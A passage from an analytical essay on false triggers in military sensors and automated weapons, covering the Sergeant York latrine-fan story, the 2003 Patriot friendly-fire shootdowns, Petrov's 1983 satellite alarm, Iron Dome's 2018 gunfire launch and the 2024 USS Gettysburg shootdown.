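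Later retellings add details. In Defense Media Network's account, the gun was assigned to a fast drone but locked on to the fan instead, "apparently" because it classed the fan as a slow-moving target. This account also moves the reviewing-stand incident to a date after the fan incident. In Today I Found Out's *Forgotten History* (2017), the gun ignores a passing drone and marks the fan as a "low priority, slow-moving target". Easterbrook's account of the fan mentions neither a drone nor a label.

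The added details don't fit together well. In Radar Auto the gun turned to the highest-priority target, so it would not have turned to a low-priority fan instead of a drone it had detected. Either the radar had missed the drone, or the crew had selected the fan. Both are possible, but people usually cite the story to illustrate a different mistake.

The press got at least one other story about this gun wrong. After the Army released film of tests in 1985, reporters concluded that the Army had faked the hits by blowing up the drones from the ground. Ditton cites an Army lawyer who witnessed the tests and said that the gun had hit the drones and knocked them out of control before the range safety officer destroyed them.

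### Whether the blades caused the lock-on

Accounts report that the radar locked on to the fan during a test, which means that the tracking radar was following an echo. It does not mean that the computer had identified the object as a helicopter or was confident that it was one. No account reports that the gun fired at the fan.

The fan's blades are a plausible cause, because a fan's echo has the same structure as a hovering helicopter's. The drone test counts somewhat against this explanation, because the radar couldn't find the drone without extra reflectors even though its rotors were turning.

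Distance could explain the difference, because a reflector 500 metres away returns about 4,000 times as much power as the same reflector at four kilometres. A small metal fan nearby could easily give a stronger echo than a distant rotor. But the published accounts don't give the distance to the latrine, the radar mode or the symbol on the display, so the blades are only one of several possible explanations. The fan story illustrates how a spurious trigger could work, but it is poor evidence of how often such triggers occur.

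### What the official tests measured

The official tests provide much better evidence about the gun's other faults. The table lists reaction times from 1984 Senate testimony, cited by Ditton, and reliability and availability figures from the 1984–85 tests, reported by the General Accounting Office.

| Measure | Required | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, fixed-wing aircraft | 8 seconds | 11–19 seconds |
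| Reaction time, hovering helicopters | 8 seconds | 10–11 seconds |
| Time available for operations | 90% | 64% at best |
| The same, counting waits for parts and administration | 90% | about 33% |
| Running time between failures, whole gun | 37 hours | 21 hours |
| Average repair time | 0.5 to 1 hour | 2 hours |

Shells took about seven seconds to reach the gun's maximum effective range of four kilometres. A helicopter that rose into view at that distance would therefore have had 17 or 18 seconds before the first shells arrived, instead of the planned 15.

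The gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested. Two of the failures concerned the correct identification of "certain incoming objects", and the details are classified. These failures probably had nothing to do with the latrine fan, since a fan is not an incoming object and the phrase more naturally describes aircraft or missiles.

The specifications applied to controlled conditions, but the Army also ran mock battles from April to June 1985, with 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. It would judge the gun effective if friendly losses to air attack were 27% to 36% lower than with the Vulcan, the older gun it was meant to replace. The Army's evaluators disagreed about the result. One group doubted that 51 trials were enough to judge the gun, gave more weight to over 1,200 separate opportunities to engage aircraft, and found the gun ineffective. A second group left out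 trials in which the aircraft posed no threat and concluded that the gun had met the standard.

The Army officially held that the Sergeant York was significantly better than the Vulcan, though it conceded that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters. Senior officers also argued that the eight-second requirement did not represent modern combat. The Defense Department defended the more favourable final assessment by saying that it drew on additional and more valid results.

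Easterbrook argued that the gun could not hit a dodging aircraft, and that the Army had dealt with this by assuming Soviet pilots would not dodge. Lieutenant General James Maloney, who headed the programme, had told him that no computer could handle such a target. The Pentagon's new independent test office found that the gun was only marginally better than existing weapons and broke down too often for combat.

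Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the test office's view and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, when the Army had received 64 of a planned 614 guns. Time reported that he said the programme was "not worth the costs". By then Soviet helicopters could attack from beyond the gun's range, a serious problem even with a perfect classifier, so the cancellation is not evidence that the fan story is true.

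### Objects that nobody put on the test plan

A laboratory benchmark contains only the objects that somebody chose to record, but a radar on a firing range has to cope with whatever is there, including the latrines, generators and parked vehicles of the people who work there. A field trial can therefore reveal a lookalike that no engineer thought of. If *Defense Week* was right, the latrine fan was one of these.

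Such a discovery is useful only if somebody records it. In the 1985 trials a data link logged the crew's switch actions and the radar's locks, which would have settled most of the open questions about the latrine. But Babbitt and colleagues analysed only complete engagements, so all 271 sequences ended with a crew member pulling the trigger. If a gun had locked on to a generator and the crew had recognised the mistake and moved on, the event would not have counted. Because the crews disliked Radar Auto, the trials could also show less about which targets the turret would have chosen by itself.

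A single lock-on doesn't give an error rate either. That would require knowing how many fans the radar had scanned, at what distances and for how long, including the times it did not react. Finding the cause would have been much easier. The testers could have switched the fan off and on several times with the radar pointed at the latrine. If the lock broke whenever the blades stopped, their motion was the trigger; otherwise, the radar was probably tracking the housing or the building.

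## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after classifying them as missiles, killing three airmen. Military boards investigated both losses, so the evidence is much better than for the latrine fan. The first loss is fairly well explained, but published accounts of the second differ on whether the radar misidentified a real aircraft or tracked a missile that did not exist.

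### How Patriot classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew. *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) explains that the battery's computers calculate each object's height, speed and path, use them to tell aircraft from various types of missile, and show the result as an icon on the crew's screen. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

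Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Hawley had worked with Patriot as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. The Army at first told units not to use this mode, but reversed that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to manage every step.

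Patriot batteries were deployed in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, but they had no assigned role against aircraft.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 11.48 p.m. Greenwich time on 22 March (2.48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait), Tornado ZG710, a Royal Air Force (RAF) strike aircraft, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives its altitude as 17,938 feet (about 5.5 km), just after the pilot had begun to descend.

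A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The object was actually an aircraft. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the aircraft's transponder and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Patriot missile instantly killed the two men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

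The system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them when it started its descent. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

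Both features are spurious in the sense used for the helicopter and the fan. An anti-radiation missile comes down towards a radar and doesn't answer radio queries, but the same is true of an aircraft with a broken transponder landing near a battery. Unlike a closed-set classifier, Patriot could label an object "unknown", but this didn't help when an aircraft met the criteria for a missile.

The Board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The Tornado would otherwise have behaved the same way, so the Board's conclusion is close to the result of a paired test, although nobody ran one. The other Tornado returned safely.

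ZG710's transponder had passed a Mode 4 check before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not indicate. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew that didn't know about the fault had no reason to use them.

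The battery could also have sent queries in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, though, ZG710 could not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

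Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because according to the Board the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had prepared them for generic threats rather than false alarms. A crew also has a strong reason not to wait if it believes a missile is coming at it.

The two governments emphasised different causes. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the transponder, the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement (Caplin, 2004). US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation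 is more convincing, because a silent transponder leads to a shot only if the criteria treat silence as a sign of a missile.

### The objection about speed

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had criticised Patriot's record in the 1991 war, thought the official explanation was incomplete. In comments printed in The Register's *Patriot missile*, he argued that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, or 2,000 feet per second. A HARM one minute away would be at least 120,000 feet (37 km) from the battery. The Tornado, flying at roughly 800 feet per second, would cover only 48,000 feet (15 km) in a minute. Postol asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a supersonic missile.

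One possible answer to Postol's question is that the criteria were broad. Engineers may have set a low minimum speed, or none at all, to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world. But speed is one of the easiest things for a radar to measure, and nobody has published the criteria, so the question remains open.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) offers a different answer. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, heard from Army sources that the battery's radar had shown the Tornado as a cruise missile. Cruise missiles can fly at about the speed of an aircraft, which would remove the difficulty. But the sources' account contradicts the official findings, and Riggs writes elsewhere in the report that both lost aircraft appeared as ballistic missiles.

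### The F-16 that fired on a battery

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radar missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had identified the aircraft as an enemy.

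The pilot made much the same mistake as the battery. The lock-on was real, and over Iraq it would normally have come from an enemy air-defence radar, but this one came from an American radar. The pilot did not rely on software to classify it, so this kind of mistake can happen even without a computer in the decision.

### The loss of the F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was one of two US Navy F/A-18 pilots returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of the shootdown near Karbala. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for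 the battery itself. The reports made the operators at all three posts "increasingly confident" that they were following one real missile. The command centre ordered two interceptors to be launched, and White was killed.

The operators had less confirmation than they thought, because two batteries with the same type of radar and the same software can make the same error, just as networks in an ensemble can share a shortcut. Confirmation from a different kind of sensor, or from someone who knew where the F/A-18s were, would have been stronger evidence.

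Hawley describes the launch differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. When the missile track appeared, the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

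After the first accident, commanders added the standby rule to separate preparing to fire from firing, but in automatic mode a single order did both. If Hawley is right, the decisive error was in that rule.

Hawley also writes that there was no missile, and that the track was false and later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile near the end of its flight and found White's F/A-18, which happened to be close enough to detect. In this version, the radar produced a false target rather than classifying White's aircraft as a missile.

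Riggs's sources said the track looked highly credible, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery itself. They said the crew could have pressed a key to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

About 100 miles further south, another battery was tracking White's companion in the second F/A-18. The jet's symbol changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile, and the battery received an order to launch. Its officers, who had more time because they were further from the front, waited, examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the first battery's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and its crew no longer trusted the system enough to shoot.

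These details come from unnamed sources, but they agree with the Board's finding that waiting would probably have exposed the mistake about the Tornado. In this second case, waiting apparently did expose the mistake.

### The ghost-target hypothesis

In a series of slides titled *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol proposes a way in which an aircraft could produce a false missile track. He presents this as a conjecture.

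Suppose two Patriot radars of the same type, in the same operating mode, illuminate one aircraft. The first radar receives the echo of its own pulse and then, slightly later, the echo of the second radar's pulse. If it treats the second echo as its own, it calculates a second object further away in the same direction. The extra distance is

d = cΔt/2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay between the two echoes. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds corresponds to 30 km of travel out and back, so the false object, or ghost, appears 15 km beyond the aircraft.

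The ghost can move quite differently from the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft flies level at a height of 9 km and a subsonic speed of 250 metres per second, moving away from a radar. Its distance from the radar grows from 10 to 15 km in about 31 seconds. With a constant 15 km added, the ghost's distance grows from 25 to 30 km, and its height falls from 22.5 to 18 km. The ghost appears to travel nearly 14 km in that time, at a supersonic speed of about 450 metres per second.

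This works only in some conditions, as Postol acknowledges in his slides. If the aircraft flew towards the radar, the same fixed delay would make the ghost climb. A ghost that came down towards the radar would need a delay that shrank as the aircraft approached. That is possible, because unsynchronised radars drift relative to each other, but this requirement makes a convincing missile track less likely.

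The geometry also makes the F/A-18 shootdown harder to explain with this hypothesis. If the second radar's pulse reaches the first radar 0.1 milliseconds late, the first radar's pulse reaches the second 0.1 milliseconds early. One ghost would appear 15 km beyond the aircraft and the other 15 km short of it. The two batteries should then disagree about where the missile is, yet the operators believed they were all following the same one. The hypothesis could still be right if nobody compared the positions closely. The Defense Science Board did find that the military's systems could not reliably match tracks from different sensors.

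Interference in general is better supported by the evidence than this mechanism. The Army acknowledged in its history of the war that electronic signals had interfered with one another and could have contributed to the F/A-18's loss, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Riggs saw false missile tracks on Patriot screens in Kuwait before the invasion. He also cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had had the same problem, and that nobody had warned the units in Kuwait. John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together.

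In the same article, Postol said that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the aircraft. A displaced track would explain such corrections, as would Hawley's account, in which the interference could have come from any source. Neither explanation is needed for the Tornado shootdown, because the aircraft's real flight path met the criteria.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

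The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by individual aircraft) in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

Suppose the system flagged all nine missiles and wrongly flagged only one friendly sortie in 10,000. It would still flag 4.1 friendly sorties, so about 31% of its flags would be on friendly aircraft.

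Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the friendly aircraft made up 18% of engagements. The two shootdowns amount to one mistaken shot per 20,500 sorties. For friendly aircraft to make up only 1% of engagements, with the same nine missiles, the rate would have to be about one in 450,000.

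These figures count only shots, and Patriot flagged many more tracks as missiles than it fired on. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and a crew caught the misidentification of the second F/A-18. Therefore, probably well over 18% of the missile flags were wrong, with people stopping most of the errors before a launch.

The number of sorties is also a crude measure of how many chances the system had to go wrong, since one aircraft could pass several of the 60 or so batteries. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, two mistaken shots would be an error rate of one in a million. A test programme would need millions of realistic trials to measure a rate that low.

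Of the eleven engagements Hawley counted, only the shot at the Tornado was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, so 100% of the targets in that class were friendly. Pooling the two kinds of missile hides this. When a threat is absent, every alarm for it is false, however accurate the classifier. This supports the Board's view that the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq had.

By the same arithmetic, a silent transponder proves little. Suppose missiles never answer an IFF query and 10% of friendly aircraft also fail to answer. With about 4,556 friendly sorties per missile engaged, there would still be about 456 silent friendly aircraft for each missile. Silence multiplies the odds that a target is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by ten, but those odds were extremely low to begin with. The Army already knew that this evidence was poor in practice. Its lessons-learned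 briefing, cited by Government Executive, described electronic identification as having "low reliability" and noted that too many queries could overload transponders.

A crew's decision should depend on the harm each kind of error could cause, as well as on base rates. A ballistic missile with a chemical warhead could have killed far more people than an aircraft carries, and soldiers expected such attacks. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missile, according to the Army's history as cited by the Arms Control Association. None of the nine missiles that Patriots engaged caused any damage.

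Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, took a harder line in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He thought the Army should have withdrawn the system until it knew why Patriot was shooting down friendly aircraft. That would have left troops exposed to missiles. After the F/A-18's loss, commanders instead let Patriots fire only with the Air Force's specific authorisation. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, but no more were fired, so the restriction was never tested against them.

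### Which causes mattered most

The two accidents shared a weapon and a training system, but several of their other causes differed.

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria fitted an aircraft coming in to land | A misread aircraft or a false track, depending on the account |
| IFF | No reply, probably because of a power failure | Role unclear |
| Communication | The battery was largely cut off | Two batteries and a command centre reinforced the error |
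| Launch | The crew fired within about a minute | An order to make ready reportedly set off an automatic launch |

The criteria and the missing IFF reply together caused the Tornado's false classification. A working transponder would have prevented it, but some transponders will always fail. The RAF recommended an in-flight check and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, which would reduce the number of aircraft flying without a working transponder. Tighter criteria would also have protected aircraft whose transponders still failed.

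Isolation probably contributed to the Tornado's loss, but it explains the F/A-18's loss less well. The batteries that tracked the F/A-18 were in contact with each other and with the command centre, and this contact made their crews more certain of a mistake. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told Government Executive that the difficulty was combining data from many different sensors. Better communication links help only if they carry information that can contradict the first report.

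Doctrine and training contributed to both losses. The Army had trained crews to trust the system, although operational tests had shown that it misclassified targets. Hawley reports that the crews' training and procedures did not reflect these findings, and that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem. He had warned the Army about overreliance on automation in 1992, so he has a stake in this explanation. But the RAF Board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training to trust the system, and the Army's own inquiry found the crews' training too limited for such a lethal weapon.

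The evidence therefore suggests that doctrine was the main common cause of the shots, though not of the false classifications. Under that doctrine, crews treated an uncertain symbol as a reason to fire at once. They had mostly done what the Army had taught them, so individual blame is a poor explanation. The news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* states that investigators found violations of launch procedures in the F/A-18 case, but the released findings did not specify them. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

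### What the inquiries could not settle

The RAF Board could use the Tornado's wreckage, its flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses to establish what hit the aircraft, how high it was flying and whether its crew had tried to eject. It could learn from documents which procedures applied and which IFF codes the battery lacked. It is harder to establish what appeared on the Patriot display, and exactly when, without a recording from the battery.

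Postol inferred from the RAF's findings that the battery's data recorder had not been running. He argued that without a recording, nobody could be certain that the battery had queried the Tornado properly, or even that the Tornado's transponder had failed. His inference is plausible but uncertain, because the Ministry of Defence published only a six-page summary. The Board based its conclusion about the transponder on the lack of evidence that it answered anyone during the mission, as well as on the Patriot crew's word.

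The evidence on the F/A-18 is poorer. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders worked, and that soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spare parts. Central Command took 20 months to release a summary, which did not explain how operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile. The Defense Science Board wrote that, for the friendly-fire incidents generally, there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

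The Defense Science Board's full report and the Army's inquiries are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a cause missing from the public record was withheld or never found. Hawley's statement about interference carries some weight because he had read the Army's inquiry documents, but he published no measurements to support it.

The finding that a delay would have saved the Tornado is also a judgement about something that didn't happen. With a recording of the radar data, engineers could have replayed the approach past the moment of firing and seen when the symbol changed. They could also have added an IFF reply or removed another radar's pulses without changing anything else. Without a recording, they would have had to recreate the fault. A trainer from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, was with the unit in Kuwait and wanted to reproduce the false tracks so that crews could practise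 on them, but he couldn't get the system to produce them.

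## Other false triggers in warning and weapon systems

Echoes from the moon, sunlight on clouds, machine-gun fire and flocks of birds have all set off military warning systems or weapons. The table compares nine cases from 1960 to 2024. The physical source is known in seven cases, probable in the Soviet satellite case and unknown in the F-16 case.

| Case | Physical source | Feature shared with the expected target | Action that followed | What stopped it or failed to |
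|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, Greenland, 1960 | The rising moon | Echo that appeared to come from missile range | Warning to the air defence command; bombers made ready | An engineer recognised the moon from a description by telephone |
| Vietnam, 1968 | Allied ships | Slow movement at sea level | Jets fired missiles; seven dead | A second radar showed the same blips |
| Korean airliner, 1983 | Boeing 747 off course | Position close to a US spy plane's; four engines | A fighter shot it down; 269 dead | The pilot reported flashing lights, but controllers did not react |
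| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Probably sunlight on high clouds | Bright infrared light over a missile field | Warning of five launches | The duty officer reported a false alarm |
| Alaskan radar, 1990 | Flocks of birds | Detections that formed a plausible track | False aircraft reports overloaded a control centre | New software |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Chaff from USS Missouri | Perhaps a strong radar echo | The gun fired; about four rounds hit the Missouri | Nothing; the gun was in automatic mode |
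| F-16 over Iraq, 1996 | Unknown | Cockpit warning of radar illumination | The pilot fired a missile | Analysis came only afterwards |
| Iron Dome, 2018 | Machine-gun fire | Ballistic path towards a town | 10 to 20 interceptors launched | Nothing; the crew had five seconds |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Two US jets coming in to land | Not published | Two missiles fired; one jet lost | Faulty identification equipment; the second missile missed |

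According to TIME's account of a US board of investigation's findings, the 1968 attack began when radar teams on hills near the border between North and South Vietnam saw low, slow-moving blips and took them for North Vietnamese helicopters. Nobody had detected such helicopters crossing there before. Over two successive nights, the crews of F-4 Phantom jets found moving blips on their own radars and fired missiles that sank a US patrol boat and hit an Australian destroyer. A South Vietnamese officer reported 13 helicopters destroyed, and several ships reported attacks by enemy aircraft. Both reports seemed to confirm that enemy aircraft were present, but they were results of the original mistake.

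The evidence is thinner for two of the other cases. US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* describes how the Phalanx gun on USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of reflective material that the battleship Missouri had released to mislead radar-guided missiles. Chaff gives a strong echo by design, but the Department writes only that the gun malfunctioned "for some reason". In 1996 an F-16's instruments told its pilot that an Iraqi radar was illuminating the aircraft. Later analysis found no support for this, and the Pentagon did not explain the error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Didn’t Target Pilot Who Fired Missile in Iraq*. (The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 had at least responded to a real radar.)

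### Sunlight and the Soviet satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the view from the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, at an altitude of almost 32,000 km. Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile field in Montana, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun.

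The satellite's sensors detected infrared light from a missile's hot exhaust. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one sensor. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight at the satellite, like mirrors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to prevent false alarms from background light, which the long path through the atmosphere would absorb. But the shallow angle also made the mirror-like reflection possible, and light from high clouds avoids much of that absorption.

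Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess. As some support for it, they note that the next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different kind of orbit to watch the same missile fields. With satellites watching from two very different angles, at least one would always have a view free of reflections.

This trigger would have been hard to discover in trials because it requires high clouds over a particular place, at a particular time of day, near the equinox. According to a case study by Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, the satellite system had entered service only the year before, so it had been through at most one earlier autumn equinox.

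The five reported launches were much weaker evidence than five independent detections would have been. Suppose a satellite has a 1% chance of a false detection on a given night. The chance of five independent false detections would be one in ten billion. But if one alignment of sun and clouds can cause all five, the chance may still be close to 1%.

The system gave its warning the highest reliability rating. Chatham House reports that the rating made Petrov more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to assign it in those conditions. He also reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

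Petrov had no confirmation from ground radar either, but he can't have learned much from that at first. Forden and colleagues give the radars' warning time as up to 15 minutes and the satellites' as perhaps 30, so for roughly the first 15 minutes the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the missiles were real.

Chatham House writes that Petrov checked readings from other satellites in the system and that they matched the first warning. Either those satellites had nearly the same view of the reflected sunlight, or the reflection doesn't fully explain the false alarm.

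### Machine-gun fire and Iron Dome

Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets. Late on 25 March 2018 it launched a salvo of interceptors over the edge of the Gaza Strip, although nobody had fired a rocket. Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise there, and Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said the radars had registered heavy machine-gun fire as rocket launches. Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, quotes him as saying that the object they detected "acted ballistically for all intents and purposes".

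That description is physically accurate. Once a rocket's motor burns out, the rocket follows an arc shaped by gravity and air resistance, as a bullet does. The system uses an object's path to predict where it will land, and these bullets seemed to be heading for the community of Zikim. A bullet is much smaller than a rocket and should give a weaker echo, but the army had made the system more sensitive. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports that the army did this because of demonstrations planned for the following weeks. Lower thresholds presumably let through echoes that the system would otherwise have ignored.

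Haimovich denied any human or technical error. The battery commander had five seconds to decide, and a missed rocket could kill people. Ahronheim puts the number of interceptors fired at 10, each costing about $50,000, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, puts it at about 20.

A calculation shows why a commander might accept such mistakes. Suppose a rocket that gets through would do $10 million of harm on average, and a salvo of ten interceptors would certainly stop it. Firing is then worthwhile if the chance that the rocket is real exceeds 5%, which means accepting up to 19 false salvos for each real rocket. With 20 interceptors, the threshold is 10%, or up to nine false salvos for each real rocket.

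The sirens also sent thousands of people to shelters, and Gross points out that false alarms can make residents less likely to heed the next one. An Israeli tank later shelled two Hamas positions. By then, according to Zitun, the army had announced that there had been no rockets, but it cited the gunfire itself as the reason for the shelling. Gross suggests that the army may have wrongly believed the exercise was aimed at Israel. If so, the army misinterpreted the same gunfire again after correcting its first mistake.

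Gunfire was already known to trigger Iron Dome. In November 2015 the system fired an interceptor after gunfire inside Gaza, as Ynetnews reported at the time in *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). Recent upgrades had made the system more sensitive that time too. The interceptor blew up in mid-air when it became clear that there was no target, which limited the damage, but the missile was still lost.

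### The jets that USS Gettysburg fired on

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Hours earlier the carrier's strike group had launched its first attack on the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the Houthis were firing drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships in response. An F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets was coming in to land on the carrier. The cruiser's crew mistook it for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. The crew then fired at a second F/A-18F, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

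TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the voyage, sometimes displaying out-of-date signals or failing to match signals to radar tracks. If it had worked, it would have identified the jets correctly, but the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty. The data link that shares aircraft positions between ships had also dropped out many times. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

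The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also received no IFF reply, probably because of a fault in the aircraft, whereas the Gettysburg's fault was in the ship. If a display stops showing replies, friendly jets and missiles both appear without one, so a missing reply doesn't change the odds that a contact is hostile. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat the missing reply as evidence of an enemy.

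The Navy has not published which features of the jets' tracks matched a missile. A jet landing on a carrier descends towards a group of ships, as an anti-ship missile may do, so the approach is an obvious candidate. Real missiles had been in the air that night, which made the identification more believable.

The investigators nevertheless held the cruiser's captain responsible, judging that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The strike group's legal officer had better information. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the officer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, where the display had earlier shown a missile. A voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order.

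U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak support for the captain from his crew, and a lack of cohesion in the group as causes. These are a reasonable part of the explanation, since the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier. But the summary omits the IFF fault, which officers told reporters also affected other warships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting its ships' combat software, which suggests it took the technical cause more seriously than the summary implies.

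### Why some alarms ended harmlessly

The people who handled the nuclear alarms had minutes to check them. Chatham House estimates eight to 15 minutes for Soviet officers, compared with five seconds for the Israeli battery commander. But extra time helps only if somebody uses it to get different evidence. The two attacks on allied ships in 1968 were a day apart, and the second repeated the mistake of the first.

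On 1 September 1983, Soviet radar operators mistook a Korean airliner for a US reconnaissance plane. According to Chatham House, they were following an RC-135 when its path crossed that of the airliner, a Boeing 747 that had strayed off course. They lost the first aircraft and picked up the second in its place. The controllers had time to send a fighter after it, and the pilot reported flashing lights, which a spy plane would have little reason to show. The report did not alarm the controllers, and they ordered him to fire.

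Checking a warning against a different kind of sensor has a better record. In November 1979, software for simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed into the live displays of NORAD, the US–Canadian air defence command. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) recounts how the president's security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about to wake the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. In June 1980 a faulty chip inserted false missile counts into messages, and commanders again called off the alert because the satellites and radars showed nothing. Both alarms came from computer faults rather than misleading sensor signals, but the same check would also catch some lookalikes. When the Thule radar received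 an echo from the moon, for example, an infrared satellite would not have seen missile exhaust.

The sensors have to differ in a way that helps identify the target. In 1968 the teams on the hills and the jets both used radar, and a ship appears as a slow, low blip on either. The attacks took place at night, and the Phantom pilots never saw their targets. In daylight, a look at the sea would have shown that they were ships.

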